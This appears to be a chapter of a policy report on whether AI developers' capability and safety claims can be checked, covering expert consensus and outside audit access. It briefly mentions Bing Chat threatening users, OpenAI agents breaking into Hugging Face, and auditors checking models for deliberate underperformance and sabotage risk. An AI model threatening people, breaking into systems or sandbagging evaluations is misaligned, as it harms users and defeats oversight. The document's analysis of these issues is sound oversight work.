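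Companies do not always explain publicly why their AI systems failed. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat occasionally threatened users when it launched in February 2023. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft fixed the faults without ever publishing a report on what had caused them.

Researchers can also tilt a study through its design. When Meta's staff looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration with Meta, on harm to the 2020 American election, used a stricter standard. It found that people who stopped using the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Chance would produce a difference that large 1.5% of the time, but the figure rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers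 therefore treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the standard Meta's staff had used for benefits.

The correction was good practice. The problem is applying a stricter standard to harms than to benefits. AI developers have the same freedom to choose a standard when they decide how many attempts a model gets or which uncertain cases to leave out, as OpenAI did with its agents' success rates.

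### Are academics and evaluators independent?

Not all academics are independent of the developers, even though they aren't counted as insiders. Casper and colleagues reproduce a 2020 finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. A grant or a summer job from ten years ago is a weak tie. But Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics get a growing share of their income from second jobs, and the records used in that study miss most consulting fees, so current ties are more common than the data show. Academics who hope to join a developer also have a reason to avoid offending it, which a disclosure form wouldn't show.

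Some articles don't disclose their authors' ties to companies. Casper and colleagues examined an article by 17 researchers that urged governments to demand strong evidence before committing to strict AI rules. Five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article didn't mention, among them a vice-president of AI research at Meta and several company founders. The authors later added a note that some of them had affiliations beyond their universities, without saying which. The article may still be right, and Casper and colleagues, who argue for early regulation, had their own reason to look closely at its authors.

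Professional evaluators have interests too. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept significant free use of AI companies' models, and it names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those that have provided access and free use. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public version.

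An evaluator that needs access to the next model has a reason not to offend the company that grants it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Several co-authors work at METR, so this is partly a description by evaluators of their own position.

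METR has nevertheless published sharp criticism, for instance of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. This is decent evidence that dependence on access doesn't silence it, but the evidence is incomplete because readers can't see criticism that an evaluator withheld. METR's funding may also bias it in the other direction. Its donors fund it to study the risks of AI, and an organisation with that purpose could be a little too ready to believe that a model is powerful.

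The AI Security Institute answers to the British government. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister on AI. The government may want the institute to find threats early, but it may also want to stay on good terms with companies it hopes will invest in the country.

According to its *Support us* page, Epoch AI has worked with government agencies around the world, does no lobbying and takes no position on AI policy. The last two policies address political bias, but they wouldn't have prevented its problem with FrontierMath, where the developer that paid for the questions also owned them. It therefore matters who pays for a particular test as well as who funds the organisation.

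### Does affiliation change the findings?

The pattern is well documented in other industries. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research showing that studies funded by drug and medical device makers routinely report higher effectiveness than other studies. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Reviews by authors with money from the soft drinks industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. The cancer drug study that Goldman cites also fits this pattern.

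A company can produce this effect without corrupting anyone. Suppose half the scientists in a field use a method that favours the company's product in 70% of studies, and the other half use one that favours it in 30%. If everyone publishes equally often, half the studies are favourable. The company then gives grants only to the first group, and the money lets them publish three times as many studies as the others. The favourable share rises to 60%, although every scientist still reports what they found. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

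How much sponsorship bias matters in AI depends on how easily others can check the claim. A drug trial takes years and few people can repeat it, so the sponsor's choices can go unchallenged for a long time. When a developer publishes a public model's score on a public test, others can run the test within days. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's results closely matched the published scores. If sponsorship had inflated those scores as much as it seems to have biased some medical research, the comparison should have shown it.

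Drug companies also have a simpler interest than AI developers. They want a drug to look both effective and safe, and these are separate findings. An AI developer may want the same ability to look impressive to customers and harmless to regulators. It isn't obvious in advance whether the company would overstate or understate a model's skill in biology or hacking, so an outsider can't correct for bias by reducing the reported figure by a fixed amount.

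Claims about effects on users, or about how fast a developer's own research is going, resemble the medical and social media cases much more closely, because the company holds the data, chooses the measure and decides whether to publish. It is reasonable to expect a similar bias, though we can't estimate its size from the evidence on other industries.

The direct evidence about AI is more about which questions researchers ask than what they find. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and work on ethics and bias now comes only from the universities. Of the company papers, 4% dealt with high-stakes matters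 in real use, such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion.

The figure for universities was 6%, so academics have neglected these subjects almost as much. Strauss and colleagues suggest one reason is that only the companies have records of how people use their products. They used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help sort the papers, and they didn't test whether the companies' results are wrong. They did find that the companies' work gets more attention. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies' papers on generative AI in general had about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for the universities' papers. So when developers don't study a subject, the whole field is likely to know less about it.

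### Reasons to trust insiders anyway

Insiders have seen evidence that nobody else has, and they understand it. An engineer who has worked with a model every day for two months knows things about it that an evaluator can't learn in two weeks. Developers have also volunteered a lot of unflattering information. Anthropic reported that all ten repeats of its search for the enzyme failed, and OpenAI withdrew its support for a test that its own models did well on.

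But if a developer never measures something, its employees have no better evidence about it than outsiders do. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on the safety of children using its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on the subject. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

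Another reason for trust is that a developer has a reputation to lose. Weil deleted his post about the Erdős problems after Bloom explained what was wrong with it. Suppose an exaggeration gains a company G, and exposure would cost it L. If p is the probability of exposure, the exaggeration pays only when

G > p × L

If a developer would lose ten times as much from being exposed as it would gain from exaggerating, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to make honesty the better policy. That condition isn't demanding, which may be why outright fabrication seems to be rare.

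The probability p that outsiders catch a false claim depends on how many of them can examine it. If each has a 20% chance of noticing that it is false, and they work independently, five outsiders will catch it 67% of the time and twenty will catch it 99% of the time. Another twenty would add almost nothing, so a field doesn't need as many experts outside the developers as inside them. But p drops sharply when the number who can examine a claim falls from five to one, or to zero. For a claim based on private logs, p may be close to zero however many experts there are. And if the experts all make the same mistakes, their effective number is lower than their head count.

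### Will a rival speak up?

Employees of rival developers may be the best-qualified critics, since they have the skill, the computing power and a motive to find mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and a researcher at one company can try the other's product on the day it comes out.

However, rivals don't always have opposite interests. If Larkfield says its model is better than a competitor's, the competitor loses customers and will want to prove Larkfield wrong. But the competitor may be content with a claim that AI has doubled the speed of Larkfield's research, because investors who believe it will want to invest in the competitor too. The competitor may also be planning a similar announcement.

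This affects how much a reader can learn from a rival's silence. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims are true and that the rival wrongly objects to 5% of the true ones. If the claims hurt the rival, it might also object to 60% of the false ones. It would then stay silent on 285 true claims and 280 false ones, so its silence would raise the probability that a claim is true from 30% to about 50%. If the claims make the whole industry look good, the rival might object to only 10% of the false ones. It would then stay silent on 285 true claims and 630 false ones, so its silence would raise the probability only to about 31%.

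Rival developers can test a company's public models but can't see its unreleased models or internal records, so their expertise is least useful where outsiders have the least information. Engineers who often change jobs may also not want to antagonize a possible future employer.

### What are dissenting insiders worth?

Some employees speak against their employer's interest, and their claims deserve to be taken seriously because they make them at personal risk. Frances Haugen leaked documents on Meta's internal research, including evidence that Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite Timnit Gebru, who by their account lost her job at Google after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models.

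Haugen's documents were more valuable than her opinion would have been because other people could read them, and Meta could dispute what they meant but not that the research existed. An employee who resigns and says only that she has lost confidence in the company gives outsiders much less to check. She shows that she is sincere by giving up a very high salary, but she could still be mistaken.

These cases also concerned harm, which the companies wanted to play down. A warning that a model is too powerful is harder to interpret because it can also advertise the product. If a Larkfield researcher resigns over such a fear, she supports the company's claim about the model's power, so on that point she isn't testifying against its interest. Her knowledge may also come from the same internal demonstrations her colleagues saw.

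An employee who says the model is weaker than advertised is speaking against the company's interest. But an employee who thinks the model is overrated has less reason to resign publicly than one who thinks it might kill people. Outsiders are therefore likely to hear far more from alarmed employees than from unimpressed ones, whatever the proportions inside the company.

### Which claims suffer most?

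The shortage of independent experts hardly affects the checking of mathematical proofs written in Lean, since anyone with a decent computer can re-run the check and most of the people who can judge whether the theorem is stated correctly work at universities. The Yang–Mills proof was an exception only because OpenAI and Gross restricted who could read it. Scores on public tests are nearly as easy to check while the model is available for purchase, because several groups can run the tests and rival developers have a reason to.

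Testing claims about real-world effects, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, is limited more by money and time than by a shortage of qualified people. Testing whether a model can attack computer networks requires staff with more specialised skills, and usually early access to the model.

Scrutiny is weakest for claims about a developer's own research, claims about unreleased models, and assurances that a model isn't dangerous. Few outsiders see the evidence, insiders have a stake in the claims, and rivals may be happy to let them stand. More outside experts wouldn't help much unless they could also see the records.

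If they could, the number of testers would soon matter. If one of the AI Security Institute's deepest assessments takes ten people four weeks, fifty a year would take 2,000 person-weeks, or about 45 people working full time. The institute could just about manage that with half of its technical staff. Having three independent teams examine each model would take about 135 such people whom the developers had not already hired.

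## What can a broad expert consensus add?

Few of the people qualified to judge a frontier model will ever test one, but it is easy to ask them what they think. Governments rely heavily on their answers because they have to make decisions about AI long before anyone has replicated most capability claims. The value of an expert consensus depends partly on the method used to find it. The three main methods are surveys, panels of forecasters and negotiated reports.

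### Three ways to find out what experts think

Survey organisers choose a group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and send each person the same questions. People answer alone, so a senior colleague can't sway them, and the spread of answers shows how much they disagree. A summary figure can hide this disagreement. If 100 researchers expect a milestone in 2030 and another 100 expect it in 2070, the median is 2050, even though nobody chose that year.

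Surveys can also be slow. In September 2026, AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, published answers it had collected in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3. Over those 21 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow eightfold if it doubled every seven months, or about 38-fold if it doubled every four. The survey is still useful for tracking how opinion changes, but it doesn't show what researchers think of today's models.

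A panel of forecasters answers questions that will have a definite answer by a set date. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) puts such questions to AI experts and to "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. Each person gives a probability, and the organisers can score it later. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Forecasters therefore build up the kind of track record that Goldman considers a layperson's best evidence.

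In a negotiated report, writers draft a text, reviewers object to parts of it, and the writers revise it until most contributors can accept it. The result can explain evidence and reasons, which a probability can't. But a sentence such as "progress may slow" is hard to score against later events, and contributors who disagree can often settle on vague wording.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

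The best-known negotiated report on frontier AI grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the writing team of more than 30 people. Most come from universities, think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer.

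Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft, as do academic advisers, civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept, so developers can point out mistakes and argue for changes but have no veto.

Where the contributors disagree, the text notes that "experts disagree" and usually gives the reasons for each view. For example, some expect shortages of data or energy to slow progress, while others expect AI to speed up its own development. The text seldom gives the number of people who hold each view. One exception is a pilot study in which participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

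Bengio and colleagues also mark references with an asterisk if an AI company published them or employs most of their authors. This is a good idea, but they don't apply it consistently. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, has no asterisk, although nearly all its authors worked at Google.

For progress up to 2030, the report uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

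| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support |
| Progress slows | Useful assistance with structured reasoning and computer work |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that might take a person a month, with high-level direction |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as well as people or better, though physical work mostly lags behind |

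Bengio and colleagues call all four outcomes plausible but don't say how likely each one is. The range is so wide that hardly anything that happens by 2030 could prove it wrong, which makes it a poor forecast. It is more useful as a warning to governments not to plan for only one outcome.

The contributors agree more on the present. In their conclusion, they say they largely agree on three findings, none of them about a particular model: capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and methods of managing the risks are improving but insufficient.

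### Does the UN panel show that it is independent?

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

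The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, was the panel's first assessment. The panel found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the institutions needed to do this independently "remain embryonic". In a disclaimer, the panel calls the report a broad consensus and says no member is expected to endorse every point.

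Guterres described the panel as "fully independent" at the launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown this. The panel's report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their contributions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. The secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anybody has captured the panel.

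They also object to how the panel handles disagreement. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but they think the report plays down the differences one would expect among 40 people from many disciplines and regions. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority views, and set out competing positions with the evidence for each.

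Another of Tucker and colleagues' objections applies directly to capability claims. They say the panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own models, but then relies on evidence from developers and people close to them without explaining how it corrects for this. Their example, an estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling, isn't the strongest, because it appears to come from METR, which developers don't pay.

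The panel's disclaimer partly answers the worry about governments. It states that the panel had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve the summary of each major UN climate report line by line. But outsiders can't check this statement, and it doesn't address members' interests at all. The European Medicines Agency publishes such interests in a searchable database. On disclosure, Tucker and colleagues are clearly right, and it would cost the panel little to follow their advice. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, which the article discloses.)

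The July report was meant to be a first step. The panel said it would update the report during the year and publish briefs on particular themes, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

### Do 22 signatures make a claim more credible?

In September 2026, academics and AI developers' staff published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The 22 authors include the academics Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Four of the 22 list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

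They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. They call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Research could run short of computing power or data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a leading model can take three months or more.

Their central calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that neither computing power nor data holds it back. Let A be the quality of AI software. Better software provides more or better automated researchers, who improve the software further, but good ideas also become harder to find. With λ for the benefit of extra research labour and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, A grows at a rate proportional to

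A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This result is very sensitive to the gap between λ and β. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.39, the same acceleration would take about five years. If β were larger than λ, progress would fade, and the 90% credible intervals for two of the three research areas include that possibility. The philosopher Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't become infinitely fast unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Chan and colleagues cite his paper and accept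 that they don't know how far developers can shorten slow steps such as training.

Mixed authorship makes some parts of the paper more credible than others. The academics can judge the mathematics and the economics, and their signatures are reasonable evidence that the argument has no obvious mistake. But they cannot independently check the figures on how much research AI already does, which come largely from the developers. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that the paper cites for Claude's 80% share of the company's code, so his signature is not additional evidence for that figure. In Miller's terms, the authors are socially diverse, but much of their evidence comes from a single kind of source.

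The developers' staff are more persuasive on policy. The authors suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report on their automated research, placing auditors inside them, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. These measures could slow OpenAI and Anthropic down and make them disclose more, so Pachocki and Clark are probably speaking against their employers' immediate interests. The claim that AI research is being automated quickly doesn't go against those interests, because it makes both companies look valuable.

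A list of signatures also omits anyone who was asked to sign and refused. The 22 authors are not a sample of AI researchers, and people who sign a paper already agree with it. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether most of the field shares its view or only a tenth does.

The 22 are also not independent of the other two groups. Eight of them helped with the International AI Safety Report as chair, writers, advisers or informal reviewers. At least four members of the UN panel also contributed to that report, and Bengio worked on all three documents. If the correlation between the documents' errors were 0.5, then by the formula for the effective number of experts, the three documents would be equivalent to only one and a half independent ones.

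### How good is the experts' record?

Forecasters have underestimated progress on tests. Bengio and colleagues cite an FRI study in which experts saw an even chance that models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier, which contains research-level problems. The two sets of problems differ, but a model that solves almost all the hardest ones is unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones. The experts' forecast for 2030 therefore probably came true more than three years early. FRI has said that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

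The Riemann proof was an even bigger surprise. Understanding AI reports that FRI's superforecasters had given a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Prediction markets also gave the Riemann Hypothesis low odds. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians and someone who follows AI closely, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, more than two decades later than it did.

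A single miss of this kind is weaker evidence against the superforecasters than it looks. Events they give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If they gave 10% on ten questions and exactly one event happened, their average Brier score would be 0.09, much better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Still, suppose a reader had trusted two forecasters equally, and one had said 10% and the other 50%. After the proof, the reader should think it 83% likely that the second was the better guide. Repeated misses in the same direction, as on the benchmarks, are more worrying than a single miss.

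The superforecasters were also at a disadvantage because they were outsiders. The question about "another" problem suggests that they answered after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September. Alpöge and Claude began serious work on the Riemann Hypothesis on 6 October, and only a few people could see how it was going. Any outside panel, however skilled, has the same disadvantage when it forecasts what a developer will announce next.

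Experts have also expected too much of AI. Before the laboratory trial with novices, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that chatbots would more than double the success rate, but the trial detected no benefit on its main measure. Although few participants succeeded in either group, people who doubted that mid-2025 chatbots would make beginners competent in the laboratory were closer to the result than the experts and forecasters were.

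Doubts about benchmarks have also held up well. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that high scores on a programming test don't show that a model can build working software, and that test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice. Later that month OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and contamination. Bloom was also right about the Erdős problems, but he was one specialist whose knowledge of his own list was enough without a consensus.

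In these few cases, forecasters were too pessimistic about tests and mathematics and too optimistic about beginners using AI in a laboratory. This pattern fits the gap between test scores and practical use, but confirming it would take many more scored forecasts. Still, these cases suggest that a reader shouldn't correct every expert forecast in the same direction.

### What can agreement settle?

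Experts who disagree about a probability can still agree on a policy. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on preparations that would prevent £20 billion of harm if six years of AI progress took place in two. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of such rapid progress is above 5%. The AI forecasting experts put it at 20% and the superforecasters at 8%, so both groups should support the plan. If the preparations cost £3 billion, the threshold would be 15%, and the government would have to decide which group to believe.

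A consensus can settle what a government may reasonably assume, for example that capabilities are improving quickly and that today's safeguards are inadequate. It can also correct the impression of a reader who has seen only one side's evidence. But it can't establish whether Larkfield's new model can solve research problems in combinatorics, because nearly all the experts know only what Larkfield has published.

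The experts' general opinion is still a sensible starting point, but it hardly matters when an outside test is very accurate. Suppose they think that 10% of claims like Larkfield's are true. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. A test that passes 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones would pass 99 true claims and nine false ones, so a claim that passed would have a 92% chance of being true. If the experts had started from 50%, the chance would be 99%.

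A broad expert consensus matters far more when the only other evidence is weak. An endorsement from the Larkfield insider, who endorses 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, would raise a reader's confidence in a claim only from 10% to 15%, or from 50% to 61%. Readers therefore depend most on general expert opinion when nobody outside the company can run a good test, as with claims about a developer's own research, but these are also the claims that most experts know least about.

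Any consensus also becomes outdated when specialists publish new results. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, so they couldn't consider Mythos Preview or any of the 2026 proofs. They wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way to regain it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI contained the agents, so the incident doesn't refute the statement, but Chan and colleagues cite it as an illustration of the risk. A government relying on Bengio and colleagues' February text would not have known about it.

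A large number of contributors may also depend on very few tests. The International AI Safety Report and the intelligence-explosion paper both use METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and the UN panel apparently does too. Bengio and colleagues report that agents succeed about 80% of the time on software tasks that take people half an hour, and that this task length doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about five hours after two years. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months, and at four months the task length would reach 32 hours over the same period.

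Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that METR's tasks leave out much of the messiness of real work, such as incomplete information. If this makes the measurements misleading, all three documents will be misleading in the same way, even though well over 100 people worked on them. A second organisation measuring the same thing with its own tasks would do more to make their conclusions reliable than another hundred contributors would.

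## What access and rules would let more outsiders test the claims?

An organisation that wants to measure an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and the developer decides which version the testers get, what else they can see and how long they have. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) tries to define it by dividing access into three aspects: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

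### Three kinds of access

With "black-box" access, evaluators can send prompts to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They may also get a version without safety training, or permission to switch off the filters. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. "White-box" access lets them examine and change everything inside the model.

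Deeper access to a model can make a test more accurate. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time, evaluators who ask the question 50 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If they can read the model's output probabilities, they find the 2% at once. Training the model further can also reveal abilities that its refusals would hide.

A developer could share information about the model's training data, the set-up in which customers use it, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. For test results, the company could at minimum state what it found without giving details. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

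Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The testing organisation Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat a run that went wrong.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into levels and match each level to one of the standards that the Code uses to define "appropriate":

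| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | Mostly summaries | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also test methods and detailed settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

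Charnock and colleagues base the match on their own reading of the Code, and they accept that others may read it differently. They think developers could offer AL2 now. AL3 is more speculative, because as of January no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a model whose developer keeps its inner workings private. They also note that independent replication requires access to the same model even after a newer one replaces it. None of their levels includes this, so a developer could meet AL3 and still retire the model before a second team had tested it.

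### What could auditors confirm about one claim?

Brundage and colleagues approach the problem from the reader's side, asking how much confidence an audit should give. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of a developer's safety and security claims:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
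| AAL-2 | Several months | That the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That nobody has tampered with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Almost nothing | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Larkfield says that its new model is too weak to take over a company's computer network, because it succeeded only once in 50 attempts on Larkfield's practice network.

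At AAL-1, the auditors use the model remotely for a few weeks with the safety filters off and run their own attack tests. If the model fails all 20 of their attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. They can report that they found no evidence of the ability in the time they had, but they can't rule out that a more skilled team would have got better results or that Larkfield has a stronger version in-house. They also have to rely on Larkfield's account of the original 50 attempts.

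AAL-2 auditors can check those 50 attempts. They repeat a sample of Larkfield's tests, read samples of its logs and interview staff, so they may discover that Larkfield ran 300 attempts and reported the least successful 50. They also look for signs that the model is failing on purpose, and compare statistical patterns in its output with those of the public model to confirm that customers are getting the model the auditors tested. But if five of Larkfield's 100 internal test reports contradict its claim and the auditors read 20 chosen at random, they have a 32% chance of seeing none of the five.

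At AAL-3 the auditors stay for years, have white-box access and can examine any part of the company. By accounting for Larkfield's computing power, they can establish that it hasn't secretly trained a stronger model above an agreed size. Their certificate lapses when something important changes, such as when Larkfield gives the model a new tool.

AAL-4 is for readers who think Larkfield would fake its records. At this level, several teams that share no staff or equipment make surprise inspections, test the hardware for tampering and rely on logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

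In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers, naming METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon.

Even at AAL-4, Larkfield's practice network might be a poor imitation of a real company's. With more access, outsiders can tell whether the developer is telling the truth about its tests, but someone still has to judge whether the tests are good. An accurate audit of one model can also be misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may have a well-controlled public product and also an internal model with far broader permissions.

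Their audits wouldn't cover a claim that a model can do research mathematics, since that isn't a safety or security claim, but the same access would help test it. Auditors who could read OpenAI's instructions to its agents and the agents' logs could probably tell how much of the approach to the Navier–Stokes problem came from people.

The two schemes came out in the same month and share two authors, but they define their access levels differently. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw scores for each possible next word in their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues count access to these scores as grey-box. A developer that promises "level 1" access therefore needs to say which scheme it means.

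### What have developers promised?

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and control severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks on 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their 2026 revision, Anthropic has the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere has the lowest at 8%, and the median is 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%.

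One criterion is whether the company commits to letting third parties replicate its evaluations. Anthropic scores 50%, and OpenAI and Amazon score 25%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI score 10%, and the other five score zero. Even Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether to allow replication. All twelve score zero on a related criterion, which is whether the company promises not to suppress outside evaluators' reports.

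The overall scores barely reflect outside testing, because the replication criterion counts for only 0.75% of the total. The criterion is 15% of a category, and that category is 40% of one half of one of the score's four equal parts (0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0075).

Anthropic does better on outside audits, scoring 75%, because it commits to a review about once a year. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so reviewers would check whether Anthropic followed its own steps, not whether its conclusion about a model was right.

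Stelling and colleagues grade written promises, and companies may do more than they promise. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the AI Security Institute access to models before release. In November 2025, OpenAI published a statement on how it uses external testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* as an example of developers commissioning and paying for evaluations themselves. Developers can end such arrangements at any time.

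The law may discourage companies from promising to allow outside testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it's unclear what counts as a violation. A company that says it "may consider" outside testing is harder to fine than one that promises to allow it.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

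In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the feature they are testing and, where relevant, should get the developer's own results and a list of known weaknesses. Anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in evaluating it.

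Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods, which are compulsory waits before moving between jobs at developers and auditors. The wait makes it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with a job, but it would also keep out some of the most experienced testers, many of whom used to work for developers. Temporarily barring people only from auditing their former employer would exclude fewer of them.

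The developer still usually picks the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and many securities backed by risky mortgages got the top rating.

Their remedy, published in November 2026, would make developers pay into a common fund. An administrator independent of both sides would use the money to hire independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose a different one. Evaluators would receive the same fee whatever they found.

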